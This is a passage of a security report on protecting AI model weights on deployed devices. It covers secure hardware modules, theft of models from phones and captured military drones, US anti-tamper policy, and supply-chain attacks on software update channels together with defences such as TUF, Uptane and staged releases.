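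The organisation can also withdraw the certificate when it sells a machine or discovers a breach, without waiting for the chip's manufacturer. Intel has designed a similar scheme for its own processors, and AMD has one for cloud companies.

This stops outsiders from posing as the data centre but offers no protection from the data centre itself. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's own machines. The dispute between Habryka and Anthropic was about cloud staff with this kind of access. On a customer's premises, the certificate would only prove what the developer already knew, that the customer has the machine.

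It could be more useful for controlling how widely a model is deployed. If a developer releases the weights only to listed processors, the list becomes an inventory that the system enforces, rather than a spreadsheet that somebody has to keep up to date. An untracked copy on a researcher's spare server would not run, as long as the weights never leave the sealed areas unencrypted.

Better protection may also lead developers to deploy more widely. Gekker and colleagues report that Microsoft is working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to bring confidential computing into everyday use. They expect it to let developers run closed models on customers' servers and on equipment at internet providers. If the protection makes each copy ten times harder to steal and the developer deploys ten times as many copies, the total risk stays about the same. It could rise, because the new copies would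 be in the places where physical attacks are easiest.

### The secure weight module

Gekker and colleagues interviewed more than 20 experts about priorities in AI security. Confidential computing ranked fourth in importance, and what they call a secure weight module, a device that does not yet exist, ranked eighth. The module would store the weights and do all the model's calculations inside a single tamper-resistant enclosure, like the sealed device that RAND proposed for SL5.

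A TEE is a protected area inside a general-purpose computer, surrounded by an operating system, drivers and other software that may contain flaws. The module would have none of this software. Its hardware would perform only the operations needed for inference, so an intruder would have no general commands for copying the weights. Gekker and colleagues think such a simple device might also allow formal verification, a mathematical proof that the design has certain properties. This is probably impractical for an ordinary GPU, which has billions of transistors.

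Several parts of the module still have to be invented or at least adapted.

The first is a special chip. The module needs the power of a full GPU, while the sealed boxes that already store signing keys contain fairly simple electronics. Gekker and colleagues suggest dividing the chip's memory into a store that holds the weights and a separate area for questions, intermediate results and answers. Fixed connections between the two would let the chip use the weights without copying them to the output. An independent monitor would raise an alarm if the chip did anything unusual.

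The enclosure is also hard to build. A US government standard, FIPS 140-3, already covers tamper resistance for devices that hold keys, but its designers did not explicitly have hostile states in mind. A module meant to stop them would need sensors, erasure on tampering, and protection against attackers who try to infer secrets from its power use or radio emissions. Gekker and colleagues cite leading firms' estimates that developing this level of tamper resistance would take 18 months to four years. Large models add to the difficulty. A two-terabyte model doesn't fit on any single GPU available today, so either one sealed box must hold and cool several GPUs, or the connections between boxes need protection too.

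An AI model's answers always reveal something about the model. When a key-storage box signs a message, decades of cryptographic research support the claim that the signature reveals nothing useful about the key, but nobody has a comparable theory for AI models. To limit this leakage, the module could return less detail, add a little random noise or watch for suspicious patterns of questions. Gekker and colleagues consider distillation, which trains another model on the answers, an open problem even with perfect hardware.

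Someone also has to decide who controls the module's keys and how it receives repairs. With a TEE, the chip's manufacturer controls the keys by default. Each firmware update changes what a genuine attestation report looks like, so the people checking the reports have to know about each one.

Gekker and colleagues want the module to slow computation by less than 10%, and they expect the complete device to be several years away. If it works, it will greatly reduce each copy's independent risk of theft. The main risk would then be a flaw in the shared design, which an attacker could look for by taking apart one module after another. Attackers would have that opportunity if a company sold 100,000 modules, but not if a laboratory kept 50 identical ones in a guarded hall.

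### Models inside phones and small devices

Many millions of copies of AI models are already on strangers' phones, mostly with much weaker protection. *SoK* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reviews the research on stealing these models and preventing their theft.

In an early large study, from 2019, Xu and colleagues collected 16,500 Android apps and extracted 211 models. Developers had disguised the structure of 39.2% of the models and encrypted 19.2%, so at least 41.6% had neither protection. A later project, ModelXray, examined a larger collection from three app stores and found that between 34% and 76% of the models had no protection, depending on the store. It also found one model in more than 80 apps, which users had downloaded millions of times, so a thief could take that model from whichever app protected it least.

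These figures are several years old, and developers may have become more careful since. But encrypting the file is not a strong defence, because the phone's owner controls the machine that decrypts it. For stronger protection, a developer can run the model in the phone's TEE, although a determined attacker may still learn something about the model from the phone's power use or the model's answers.

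Nayan and colleagues also tried to reproduce the published defences. They succeeded with all seven that encrypt, disguise or convert the model file in an app, but with only two of the five that use a TEE, and one of those two shields just part of the model. Two of the other three had no public code. The easiest defences to use therefore protect the model least against the phone's owner. Reproducing a defence doesn't show that it would stop a real thief. When Nayan and colleagues applied research projects to models from real apps, some performed worse than their inventors had reported, and they could use a lot of computing and battery power.

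Very small devices have fewer options. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier survey of AI on microcontrollers, the tiny computers in sensors and household appliances. The survey found that some standard protections, including ordinary encrypted communication, required too much computing power. Simpler measures, such as locking the memory and checking the software at startup, were still practical.

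Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed 71 works on on-device AI. About a quarter of the attack papers and half of the defence papers dealt with theft of the developer's intellectual property. About a third of the attack papers dealt with inputs designed to fool a model, but no defence papers did. Researchers have concentrated on keeping the model secret, even though for many of these devices it matters more that the model can't be fooled.

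Models in phones and cars are also worth much less to a thief than a frontier model. Their developers keep them small to save memory and power. Many do one job, such as spotting pedestrians or recognising a face, and some come from public collections that anyone can download. A stolen one might save a competitor some development costs, but it won't help a criminal group write attack software. Phones can run language models too, but these are far smaller than frontier models. At four bits per weight, a model with three billion weights takes up 1.5 gigabytes, while one with a trillion takes up 500 gigabytes. The weak protection on phones may therefore be a reasonable business decision for current models, though it would be a poor one for a small model with dangerous abilities.

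The greater danger from a stolen small model is often to the other devices that use it. Nayan and colleagues note that an attacker can use a leaked model to get past a security check such as face recognition. If a manufacturer puts the same pedestrian detector in every car, an attacker who extracts it from one car can search in private for images that fool it, and those images will probably fool the detectors in the other cars too. New encryption keys would not help, because the weakness is in the model itself.

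## What captured drones and other military equipment show

Armed forces face a harsher version of the stolen-phone problem, because they send equipment where an enemy can pick it up, and the enemy has laboratories, plenty of time and a strong reason to look inside. Suppose 2% of the drones an army launches land intact in enemy territory. If each drone's fate is independent, the enemy has an 87% chance of getting at least one after a hundred launches, and is practically certain to have one after a thousand. An army that uses drones in such numbers should expect some to be captured and work out in advance what the enemy will gain from them.

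### The RQ-170 in Iran

Equipment can be captured even when few copies exist. The United States built only 20 to 30 RQ-170 Sentinels, reconnaissance drones that the Air Force operates for the CIA. Analysts believe the RQ-170 is a stealth aircraft. In December 2011, Iran captured one near the north-eastern city of Kashmar.

Accounts differ on how the RQ-170 came down. Iran announced that its cyberwarfare unit had taken control of the drone and landed it, while early Western reports said it had been shot down. The US government at first denied Iran's claims. President Obama later acknowledged that the drone was American and asked for it back, which confirmed the loss but not how it happened. If Iran's account is right, other RQ-170s may have been vulnerable to the same takeover. If the drone malfunctioned, Iran gained one aircraft but no way to bring down others. The United States still flies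 the RQ-170 and used it in Venezuela in 2026, so it evidently didn't think the loss had made the others useless.

Iran later showed two drones with the same flying-wing shape, the Simorgh and the smaller Saeqeh. Both first flew in 2014, about three years after the capture, and Iran revealed the Saeqeh in 2016. By 2019 it had reportedly built ten Saeqehs and planned 50. It is less clear how much of the RQ-170 Iran copied. The Saeqeh differs substantially from it, and some versions have a piston engine instead of a jet. Photographs show that the shape is similar, but they can't show whether Iran also reproduced the sensors, the software or the materials that make the aircraft hard to detect.

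### The Shahed-136 and its copies

The United States has also copied an Iranian drone, the Shahed-136, which is cheap and explodes when it reaches its target. Russia has used Shaheds against Ukraine since 2022 and makes its own version from Iranian plans, so it did not need to capture one. Ukraine built similar drones in 2025.

By December 2025, the US military had announced a drone called LUCAS. *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone* (Simkins, 2026) describes it as reverse-engineered from Iran's Shahed-136. American forces first used it in combat in February 2026, in strikes on Iran, a little over three years after Russia began firing Shaheds at Ukraine. "Reverse-engineered" can mean anything from measuring every part to borrowing the general design. The US presumably wanted a cheap weapon that factories could make in large numbers, and American engineers had little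 need for Iranian software to build one.

American drones go missing too, and lost equipment can end up with strangers far from any battlefield. In September 2026 a fisherman pulled one out of the sea off Florida, and Eglin Air Force Base admitted that it had lost a drone. Altman and Rogoway (2026), in *Shahed-136 Clone Found By Florida Fisherman*, report that the drone he found appeared to belong to the same family as the drones that struck Iran.

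Iran and the United States each took about three years to copy captured aircraft because they had to work out a design, find engines and materials, and set up production. Someone who captures readable model weights can copy the file in hours at most and run it on any suitable computer. The history of copied aircraft is therefore a poor guide to how much time the owner of a captured model would have to respond.

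### AI drones in Ukraine

Some of the drones that fall intact in Ukraine now carry AI models. On July 6, 2026, a Russian Molniya, a mass-produced fixed-wing drone, exploded near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that Ukrainian experts believe the drone chose its final target without human help. Its operators had programmed it to fly to the gas station, where its software would pick out an object it could recognise, such as a propane tank. The drone hit a building as it approached.

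The evidence that the drone was autonomous is circumstantial but fairly strong. The Molniyas that struck the city had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and the group of about six that included this one sent no radio signals. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orins inside the drones. These are small computers that cost a few hundred dollars and are meant for civilian uses such as robotics. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that Nvidia recognised the module from photographs but denied selling it in Russia. However, the technical findings all come from the Ukrainian side, and the modules that the reporters photographed came from two drones other than the one that killed the three people.

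Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that neither the modules from the attack nor those from intact test drones had any encryption. Investigators could view the terrain images the drones used to navigate and the code that listed the kinds of object they would attack. Ukraine could use this information immediately, because it gave some idea of the drones' routes and targets. Investigators obtained it within four months, since Russia began testing these drones over Zaporizhzhia in May and the findings were public by late August.

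As of December 2026, there is no public evidence that Russia or Ukraine has recovered a working AI model from a captured drone and reused it. The published findings cover only terrain images and target lists from Russian drones that Ukraine recovered. Russia has presumably recovered Ukrainian drones with AI guidance too, but there is no comparable public account of what it found.

Recovering a model from a captured drone was probably possible. A drone that flies without a radio link has to carry its whole model, and anyone who holds an unencrypted module can read its contents. Encryption would have made this harder, but a drone that flies without a link also has to carry the key. An army that was reusing an enemy's model would have good reason to hide it, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that no army has done so.

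Still, a model that recognises propane tanks may not be worth taking, because anyone with enough suitable pictures can train one, and both sides already have plenty of combat footage. *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* (Mukhina, 2026) describes a scheme that lets up to 12 British arms companies train AI on Ukraine's battlefield data without the data leaving the country's protected system. Militarnyi's *Russia Gives Drone Developers Access to a Large Video Dataset* reports that Russia's defence ministry has built a service that gives combat data to its own drone developers. Ukraine's arrangement is sensible because it keeps the data, which would be hard to replace, in one place, while the models trained on it can go into drones that the enemy will sometimes capture.

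A captured model is probably more useful for defence. The captor can look for weaknesses shared by every drone that uses the same model, as with a pedestrian detector taken from a car. Shared hardware also helps the captor. On August 12, Ukrainian military intelligence reported finding a Jetson Orin in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom. Investigators who have learned to read the module in one weapon have less to work out when they find it in another.

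### The EP-3, its keys and its software

The best public record of the harm a capture does to the equipment's owner concerns a crewed aircraft. On April 1, 2001, a US Navy EP-3E, a plane that intercepts radio and radar signals, collided with a Chinese fighter over the South China Sea and made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days. *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (Congressional Research Service, 2001) describes the two governments' disagreement over whether China had a right to inspect the plane.

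A team from the National Security Agency and the armed forces finished a secret damage assessment that July. The Intercept's *10th Anniversary Edition EP-3 Damage Assessment* (2017) made it public. The team made the worst-case assumption that China would fully exploit whatever it got. It rated damage "low" if the United States could recover with normal effort, "medium" if recovery would take a concerted effort, and "high" if it was permanent.

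| What was left on the plane | Its condition | What the United States could do | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 encryption devices | Intact, but the crew had wiped the keys from them | Keep using the same models with new keys | Low |
| Keys for Pacific military networks | On paper, torn up by hand | Replace them within 15 hours | Low |
| The worldwide GPS key | On paper, torn up by hand | Replace it within 11 days | Low |
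| Equipment, software and laptops for intercepting signals | Damaged at most, and largely recoverable | Change methods and equipment over time | Medium |

Losing the encryption devices did little harm because their designers had assumed from the start that each one "eventually will fall into enemy hands" and had made secrecy depend on a key that normally changed every day. Every type of device left on the plane had already been compromised elsewhere, and parts of some had turned up on internet auction sites.

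Changing a key protects only future messages. If China had recorded American military traffic from March 31 and April 1 and could piece the torn paper together, it could have read some of that traffic. The assessors thought China would gain little, partly because the networks had carried little data that weekend.

The worldwide GPS key is especially relevant to wide deployment. Receivers used it to check that positioning data was genuine, so someone with the key might have been able to mislead them. The United States noticed nothing unusual during the 11 days it took to replace the key. Replacement was slow because the key had 250,000 users, some of them in other countries, and nobody had ever changed it worldwide before. It took about 18 times as long as replacing the less widely shared Pacific keys, though the lack of precedent may account for some of the difference.

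The US Space Command concluded that the next key should be sent out in advance. This makes changing keys faster, but users then hold a future key as well as the current one. The EP-3 was carrying nearly a month's worth of keys and codebook pages that had not yet taken effect. An operator that stores replacement keys on thousands of devices has to protect them from anyone who captures a device, or the replacements will be compromised too.

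The plan was to destroy the signals-interception equipment before anyone could capture it, but this went badly because the crew had little training and no suitable tools, and some of the equipment was too sturdy to break. The assessors concluded that the crew had had enough time to throw everything sensitive out of the plane. They also criticised the plan, which dated from a time when secrets were mostly in hardware and paper. The software on board included source code the mission didn't need, and the inventories were so poor that the assessors couldn't be sure what China had obtained.

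The overall harm still appears to have been limited. By July 2001, the United States had seen no change in Chinese communications that it could trace to the loss. In The Intercept's *Snowden documents reveal scope of secrets exposed to China* (2017), the intelligence historian Jeffrey Richelson said the incident might not have been "a seismic event" for intelligence, although it mattered for relations between the two countries.

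Model weights are more like the software than the keys, because their owner can't make a captured copy useless by changing them. Encrypting the weights on a device can make it similar to the EP-3's encryption devices, as long as somebody wipes the key in time. A device captured while the model is running is more like an open laptop, because the weights are already decrypted.

### How the United States decides what to protect

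Since 1999, the US Department of Defense has asked the military services to build protection against reverse engineering into weapons with critical technology. This "anti-tamper" protection is meant to help delay exploitation when the United States exports a weapon or loses one in battle, according to *Defense Acquisitions* (2008), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Typical measures are software encryption and coatings that make a component hard to take apart without damaging it. Each weapon's managers make the main decisions about its protection.

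1. They identify the critical items, meaning technology whose loss would cost the United States a military advantage.
2. They judge the risk to each item. DAU's *Critical Program Information Risk Assessment*, a training page from the Defense Acquisition University, divides this into consequence, exposure and threat. Consequence covers the advantage lost and the time and resources needed to regain it. Exposure is the likelihood that an adversary will get hold of the product. Threat includes the adversary's ability to reverse-engineer it.
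3. They choose the protection, and a team from across the department checks it.

Under this method, the same radar could need more protection in an exported fighter than at a guarded base at home. RAND's security levels for model weights are based on the attackers a company wants to stop. The military method also accounts for how likely those attackers are to obtain a particular copy, which makes it useful to a developer deciding whether to put a model on customers' devices.

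GAO found the method hard to apply. *Defense Acquisitions* (2004) reported that deciding what counted as critical was subjective, so different people reached different conclusions. In 2008, the decision was still largely up to each manager. One Air Force office spent more than two years trying different ways to make its list. Another office had identified critical items in its system, but a similar system in a different service had none listed and no plans for protection. An enemy that captured the unprotected system could perhaps learn what the other office was trying to hide. The Navy was building a database to reveal such mismatches, but the Air Force and the Missile Defense Agency weren't contributing to it.

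Managers also struggled with the later decisions. Intelligence agencies sometimes gave them contradictory threat assessments, and one office waited six to nine months for an assessment. Four of the five offices with experience choosing protection had trouble deciding how much was enough. GAO warned that adding protection late can raise costs and worsen a weapon's performance.

GAO interviewed staff from only 14 weapons programmes and didn't evaluate whether their protection was sufficient. Its findings are also old. In 2008, the Department of Defense rejected GAO's recommendation to issue department-wide direction, replying that an update already under way would deal with the problem. The department never produced the study GAO had requested in 2004 of whether its anti-tamper organisation had adequate resources, and GAO closed that recommendation as not implemented.

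The Department of Defense later issued formal rules. Its *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015) sets out who is responsible for anti-tamper policy, and its *DoDI 5200.39* (2015) requires equivalent protection for critical items across programmes. These rules address GAO's main complaint on paper, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether practice has improved because much of the detail is classified.

The same inconsistency could easily arise with AI if a developer licenses one model to a phone maker, a car maker and an army, and each judges separately how critical the model is. A thief would then target whichever of them protected it least.

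### Where a frontier model differs

A drone's model is small and does one job. Jetson Orins in the price range of those found in the Molniyas have at most about 16 gigabytes of memory, far too little for a frontier model even after compression. *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (Dubow, 2026) argues that Russia lags in frontier models but has become a leader in military uses of machine learning by investing in narrower systems. A country far behind the frontier can therefore build such a drone, and capturing one would reveal little about how to build a frontier model.

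The model in a drone also loses its value quickly, because the army that uses it can change it. Suppose a version stays in service for $L$ days. The enemy gets an intact copy after $c$ days and needs another $a$ days to find a way to counter it. The countermeasure then works against the drones in use for

$$L - c - a$$

days, or not at all if this is negative. If an army launches ten drones a day and 2% come down intact, the enemy waits about five days on average for its first copy. If it then needs 25 days to study the model, it gains 60 days against a version that stays in service for 90 days, and nothing against one that the army replaces after 30. Launching a hundred drones a day shortens the wait to about half a day, which adds only four and a half days to the enemy's gain. Once capture is quick anyway, the speed of replacement matters far more than the number of copies.

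This calculation doesn't work for theft of a frontier model, because the thief wants to use the model, not just defend against it. The stolen copy works just as well after the developer replaces the model with a better one, and it loses its special value only when other people can get something as good. Open models are only about four months behind on cybersecurity tasks, so frontier weights arguably lose that value quickly too. But four months is a long time for someone with a model that can take over a hardened test network in less than a day. A thief could also run many copies at once and use them for purposes unrelated to the original product.

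Frontier models seldom run near a battlefield, and even the ones Anthropic adapts for national-security work run in the cloud. The rate at which armies lose drones is therefore very weak evidence about the risk to a frontier model today. It would become relevant if developers could fit dangerous general abilities into models small enough for a drone, or if armies started carrying much larger computers into the field.

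Armies have a reason to put the model on the drone itself, because the drone can then keep operating when an enemy jams its radio link. Keeping the model in a distant data centre protects the weights from capture, but the drone then depends on a connection that the enemy can jam or try to take over.

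## Update channels: one compromise that reaches every copy

A drone that carries its own model can fly without a connection, but its owner will still want to correct the software or replace the weights occasionally. The same is true for owners of phones, cars and servers on customers' premises. Because every device installs what arrives through its update channel, a developer can repair a million devices overnight, and an attacker who takes over the channel can change them all without opening, capturing or even locating any of them.

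### From the developer to the device

An update goes through five steps, each of which requires a different kind of trust.

1. **Build.** The developer's computers turn source code into a program, or convert trained weights into the format the devices use. The device's owner has to trust that nobody tampered with the code, the weights or these computers.
2. **Sign.** The developer signs the finished file. The owner has to trust that the signing key is still secret and that the developer signs only what it means to release.
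3. **Distribute.** Servers, often rented ones, store the file, and devices check them at intervals for anything new. If the devices verify signatures properly, the owner has to trust these servers only to deliver the latest version on time.
4. **Verify.** The device checks the signature and the version number. The owner has to trust the code that does the checking and the public key stored on the device.
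5. **Install.** A program with extensive privileges replaces the old software. The owner has to trust it to install exactly the file that passed the check, and to restore the old version if the new one fails.

In 2020, Russian spies broke into SolarWinds, an American company whose Orion software monitors computer networks. They added malicious code to Orion before SolarWinds signed it, so the signature was genuine and customers' checks passed. In the ShadowHammer attack, which became public in 2019, intruders sent malicious software through the update tool on ASUS computers. They signed it with ASUS's own certificates, according to Axios' *"Operation Shadowhammer" hacker group invades ASUS computers* (2019).

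Other attackers have targeted distribution. *BGP hijack targets Virtualizor to deliver malicious updates* (Cimpanu, 2026) describes an attack on the maker of a program for managing web servers. For almost 33 hours in late August 2026, the attacker diverted internet traffic meant for the company and delivered malicious updates. The attacker also obtained a certificate of the kind websites use to prove their identity. Neither method works against a device that installs only updates signed with a key the developer keeps offline.

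A vendor may also have update channels that it doesn't recognize as such. Martin and Greig (2026), in *AOMEI yet to notify customers after hackers hijacked its software updates*, report that hackers got malware onto customers' computers through the channel that the backup-software maker AOMEI used for promotional pop-ups. The software didn't check that the configuration files for these pop-ups were genuine. An AI product can have several such channels, because its standing instructions, filter settings and list of permitted tools can each change what the model does, and all of them may arrive separately from the weights.

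RAND's list of 38 attacks includes attacks through suppliers and deliberate tampering with machine-learning tools, but only as ways to steal weights. Protecting a model's integrity was outside RAND's scope. A company could therefore meet a high RAND security level without securing the channel it uses to update its customers' devices.

### The arithmetic of splitting a channel

A thief looks for the least protected copy of the weights. When an attacker compromises a shared update channel, the protection of individual devices hardly matters, because a robot in a guarded building installs the same update as one on the street.

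Suppose that a million devices take updates through one channel, and that an attacker has a 1% chance of taking it over in a given year. The owner has a 1% chance of losing control of the whole fleet and a 99% chance of losing nothing. Now suppose the owner splits the fleet into a hundred groups of 10,000, each with its own independent channel and the same 1% risk. The chance of losing at least one group is

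$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

The chance of losing all hundred groups is $0.01^{100}$, which is effectively zero, and the chance of losing five or more is about 0.3%. The expected loss is still 10,000 devices a year.

| Channels | Devices on each | Chance of losing at least one group | Chance of losing every device | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1% | 1% | 10,000 |
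| 10 | 100,000 | 9.6% | 1 in $10^{20}$ | 10,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 63% | 1 in $10^{200}$ | 10,000 |

Whether splitting is worthwhile depends on how the harm grows with the number of devices lost. If it grows in proportion, the owner pays for a hundred channels without reducing the expected harm. But the harm may grow faster than that, since a country could probably cope with 10,000 out-of-control delivery robots much better than with a million. If it grows with the square of the number lost in a year, a hundred channels reduce the expected harm about fiftyfold.

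Splitting the update channel makes theft of the weights more likely, just as running several kinds of software does. An attacker who can install software on a device may be able to make it send out its weights, so splitting one channel into a hundred could raise the yearly chance of theft from 1% to 63%.

The calculation also assumes the channels share nothing. If half of the 1% risk comes from a build system they all use, the chance of losing the whole fleet never falls below 0.5%, however many channels there are. A developer can easily give each group its own servers and signing key. The build step, which the SolarWinds attackers compromised, is much harder to separate because every group runs the same model.

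### Devices reached and devices exploited

In most public cases, attackers reached far more machines than they went on to exploit.

| Case | Reached | Exploited further |
|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | Users of a Ukrainian tax program, then other machines on their networks; no reliable count | Practically everything it infected |
| ASUS ShadowHammer, 2019 | Possibly over a million computers | About 600 |
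| SolarWinds, 2020 | Fewer than 18,000 customers | About 100 |
| Russian drone firmware, 2025 | Laptops in a network of more than 400 service centres | No drones, according to the developers |
| DAEMON Tools, 2026 | Several thousand attempted infections | About a dozen |
| cPGuard, 2026 | About 2,950 servers | At least 32 |

The SolarWinds figures are fairly reliable. Krebs on Security (2020) cites a regulatory filing in which SolarWinds said that Orion had about 33,000 customers, of whom fewer than 18,000 might have installed the tainted version. The company later estimated that the attackers had hacked fewer than 100 customers, according to The Record's *SolarWinds says fewer than 100 customers were impacted by supply chain attack*. Many customers had downloaded the update but never installed it, or had installed it on isolated networks where the malicious code couldn't contact its operators.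 SecurityWeek gives the US government's count as roughly 100 companies and nine federal agencies, compared with early reports of more than 250 organisations.

The total for ASUS is less certain. The security company Kaspersky found more than 57,000 computers that had tried to install the malicious program, but it could see only machines running its own software. CNCF's *ShadowHammer*, an entry in a catalogue of supply-chain attacks, puts the possible total at over a million. The program checked each computer's hardware address against a list of about 600, so the attackers had chosen their targets in advance.

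In June 2017, Russian military hackers sent the NotPetya malware through the update channel of M.E.Doc, a tax program that many companies in Ukraine used. It spread by itself to other computers on the same networks and made their data unrecoverable. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers, and the White House put the worldwide damage at about $10 billion.

The DAEMON Tools attackers were much more selective. Kaspersky (2026) found that installers on the official website of this disk-image program had contained malicious code since April 8. The altered files carried the developer's genuine signature and went unnoticed for about a month. They were downloads rather than automatic updates, which probably limited the attack's reach. The attackers tried to collect information from most of the infected machines, which were in more than 100 countries, but sent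 a more capable program to only about a dozen of them.

The best-documented case of 2026 is the attack on cPGuard, a security program for web servers. On November 2, an attacker used stolen credentials to get into the distribution system of its maker, OPSSHIELD (*cPGuard security advisory*, 2026). The attacker uploaded eight fake versions within about five minutes, according to Zorz's *Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers* (2026). In just over 70 minutes, about 2,950 servers installed the fake update and ran it with full privileges. The Hacker News' *cPGuard Update Channel Hijacked to Backdoor Linux Servers and Collect Password Hashes* (2026) reports that the attacker was known to have retrieved 32 files of stolen data by the end of that day, each from a different server.

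That was an early count, and it understates the attacker's access, because the script was designed to leave a backdoor on every server that ran it. After regaining control of the channel, OPSSHIELD used it to send an update that removes the backdoor, but customers still have to change any passwords and keys the attacker may have copied. None of these accounts mentions a stolen signing key. If the servers had required a signature made with a key stored outside the distribution system, access to that system alone would not have been enough to make them run the script.

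### Why so few of the devices were exploited

The numbers in the last column are low mostly because the attackers chose to keep them low. Spies want to stay hidden, and each extra victim raises the chance of discovery. Following up on a victim has also taken human work. Kaspersky noticed spelling mistakes in some of the commands sent to DAEMON Tools victims, which suggests someone typed them by hand.

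AI agents could do this work on every machine an attacker reaches, so attackers may well exploit a larger share of them. OPSSHIELD thinks AI tools already make such attacks faster and cheaper. It cites the cPGuard attacker, who took only about ten hours to go from the first probe to the fake update. A skilled person might have managed that without AI, but the claim fits what AI models can now do in tests.

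Vanderlee and Carrera (2026) write in *Batten Down Your Packages*, a Google report from July, that tampering with a vendor's source code or update system "remains rare". They found only a handful of cases in 2025 and early 2026, mostly espionage against a few targets. This is somewhat reassuring for the owner of a fleet, but the attacks on Virtualizor, AOMEI and cPGuard all became public in the roughly three months after the report.

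Vanderlee and Carrera found much more trouble in open-source software, where researchers identified about fifteen times as many malicious packages in 2025 as in 2024. Developers build their products from open-source packages, so a malicious one can enter an update at the build step. In some cases, attackers tried to move from compromised AI software into the rest of a company's network.

### Two ways to do harm without changing a device's software

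The 2025 attack on Russian drone firmware did its damage by stopping updates. A volunteer group makes firmware called "1001", which adapts Chinese DJI drones for military use, for example by removing the manufacturer's flight limits. The group sends the firmware from a central server to laptops in service centres, where technicians install it on drones, and doesn't publish it. The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones* reports that hackers breached the servers, displayed false messages on the laptops and then disabled the system.

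The developers claimed to have modified about 200,000 drones by March 2025. Shakirov's *Hackers Disrupt Russia's Drone Weaponization Network* reports a later claim of 250,000 by the end of May, though outsiders can't verify either figure. The developers checked the firmware installed in the week before the attack and found no changes. Drones already in use were hard to reach this way, because they got the firmware only at a service centre. But the developers told the centres to stop using the laptops, and Shakirov estimates that this held up 500 to 560 drones a day. At that rate, a ten-day pause would delay 5,000 to 5,600 drones.

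Shakirov thinks the group chose this closed system partly to keep the firmware away from Ukraine. But the system also made hundreds of service centres dependent on a few servers, which made the service easier to disrupt.

A channel can also do harm without an attacker. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers that ran its software. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers had crashed, fewer than 1% of those running Windows. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Many of the computers couldn't start properly to download the correction, so people had to repair them by hand.

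CrowdStrike released new versions of its main program in stages but sent this type of file to everyone at once. It has since started releasing these files in stages too. A faulty settings file could similarly disable a fleet of robots, even if the developer tests every new version of the weights for months.

### Defences, and what each one assumes

The Update Framework, or TUF, is a design that academic researchers and developers of the Tor anonymity network published in 2010. They assumed that attackers would eventually steal some of a developer's keys, so they divided the job of a single signing key among four roles:

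- The root role states which keys are valid for the other roles.
- The targets role lists the files that devices may install, with their fingerprints.
- The snapshot role states which versions of these lists belong together.
- The timestamp role confirms, at short intervals, which snapshot is the newest.

The developer can keep the root and targets keys offline and use them only occasionally. A thief who breaks into the server and takes the other two keys can hide new updates from devices, but can't make devices accept a malicious file. Every statement expires, so a device that keeps receiving an old one can detect the problem. Devices also reject older versions with known flaws.

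TUF relies on each device starting with the right root keys and having a roughly correct clock. It also relies on the developer to sign only good files. It would not have stopped the SolarWinds attack, because SolarWinds itself signed the tainted program.

**Several signers.** A developer can require several people to sign each release, each with a separate key. If each of five keys has an independent 5% chance of theft in a year, and a release needs three signatures, the chance that a thief gets enough keys is about 0.12%. The developer must also avoid losing three keys itself, or it can't send updates.

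Five signatures add little security if all five signers approve whatever the same build server produces. For ordinary software, each signer can build the program separately from the source code and check that the results are identical. This doesn't work for model weights, because training a leading model a second time would cost far too much, and tiny differences in how the chips add numbers would probably produce different weights anyway. Signers can check that a file matches the one that left the training cluster, and can repeat later steps such as compression, but they can't read through a trillion numbers to see whether somebody has trained in a hidden behaviour.

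Uptane is a version of TUF that engineers at American universities and research institutes adapted for cars, which contain dozens of small computers from different suppliers. One repository lists all approved software and uses keys that the manufacturer keeps offline. A second repository, called the director, is online and specifies which version each car should install. A car's main computer installs an update only if the two repositories match. An attacker who takes over the director can send a car an unsuitable combination of genuine programs, but can't add malicious software.

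This would suit a fleet of robots whose models differ by customer or country. It assumes that no attacker compromises both repositories. Having different teams run them makes such a compromise less likely. Uptane also lets a car's least powerful computers check only the director's signature, so they depend on the main computer to do the full check.

In a **staged release**, the developer sends an update to a small group first, waits, and then sends it to the rest. If only 1% of the servers running cPGuard had received updates on the first day, the fake update would have reached about 30 servers instead of 2,950. OPSSHIELD detected the attack within 12 hours, before the second stage would have begun.

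Staging works only if the problem shows up before the update reaches the next group of devices. CrowdStrike's faulty file would have crashed the first group immediately. But nobody noticed the DAEMON Tools attack for about a month, and SolarWinds' customers had the malicious code for much longer. A first stage of a few days would probably not have caught either attack. The attacker must also be unable to change the schedule, so either the devices should enforce it or a separately protected system should control it.

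**Public logs.** The developer records the fingerprint of every release in a public log whose entries nobody can alter, and devices refuse any release that isn't in the log. This makes it much harder to release a version secretly, such as a special one for a single customer. The log doesn't reveal the weights, because nobody can reconstruct a file from its fingerprint.

This could have helped in the AOMEI case. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Investigating Ephemeral Supply Chain Tampering* (2026), the attackers altered the files for only five to ten minutes at a time before restoring the originals. AOMEI couldn't find the cause after the first warning in June, and the attackers struck at least twice more. If the software had accepted only logged files, the attackers would have had to leave a permanent record of each change. But a log helps only if somebody watches it and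 all devices see the same one.

**Signed model files.** In 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a tool for signing AI models. It records a fingerprint of every file, including weights and settings, and signs the whole list. People who download a model from a public library can then check it against the developer's signature, even if an intruder has taken over the library. This protects them only if they know which key belongs to the developer and run the check. Anyone who compresses or fine-tunes the model has to sign the new version, and users have to trust that person too.

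### The cost of waiting

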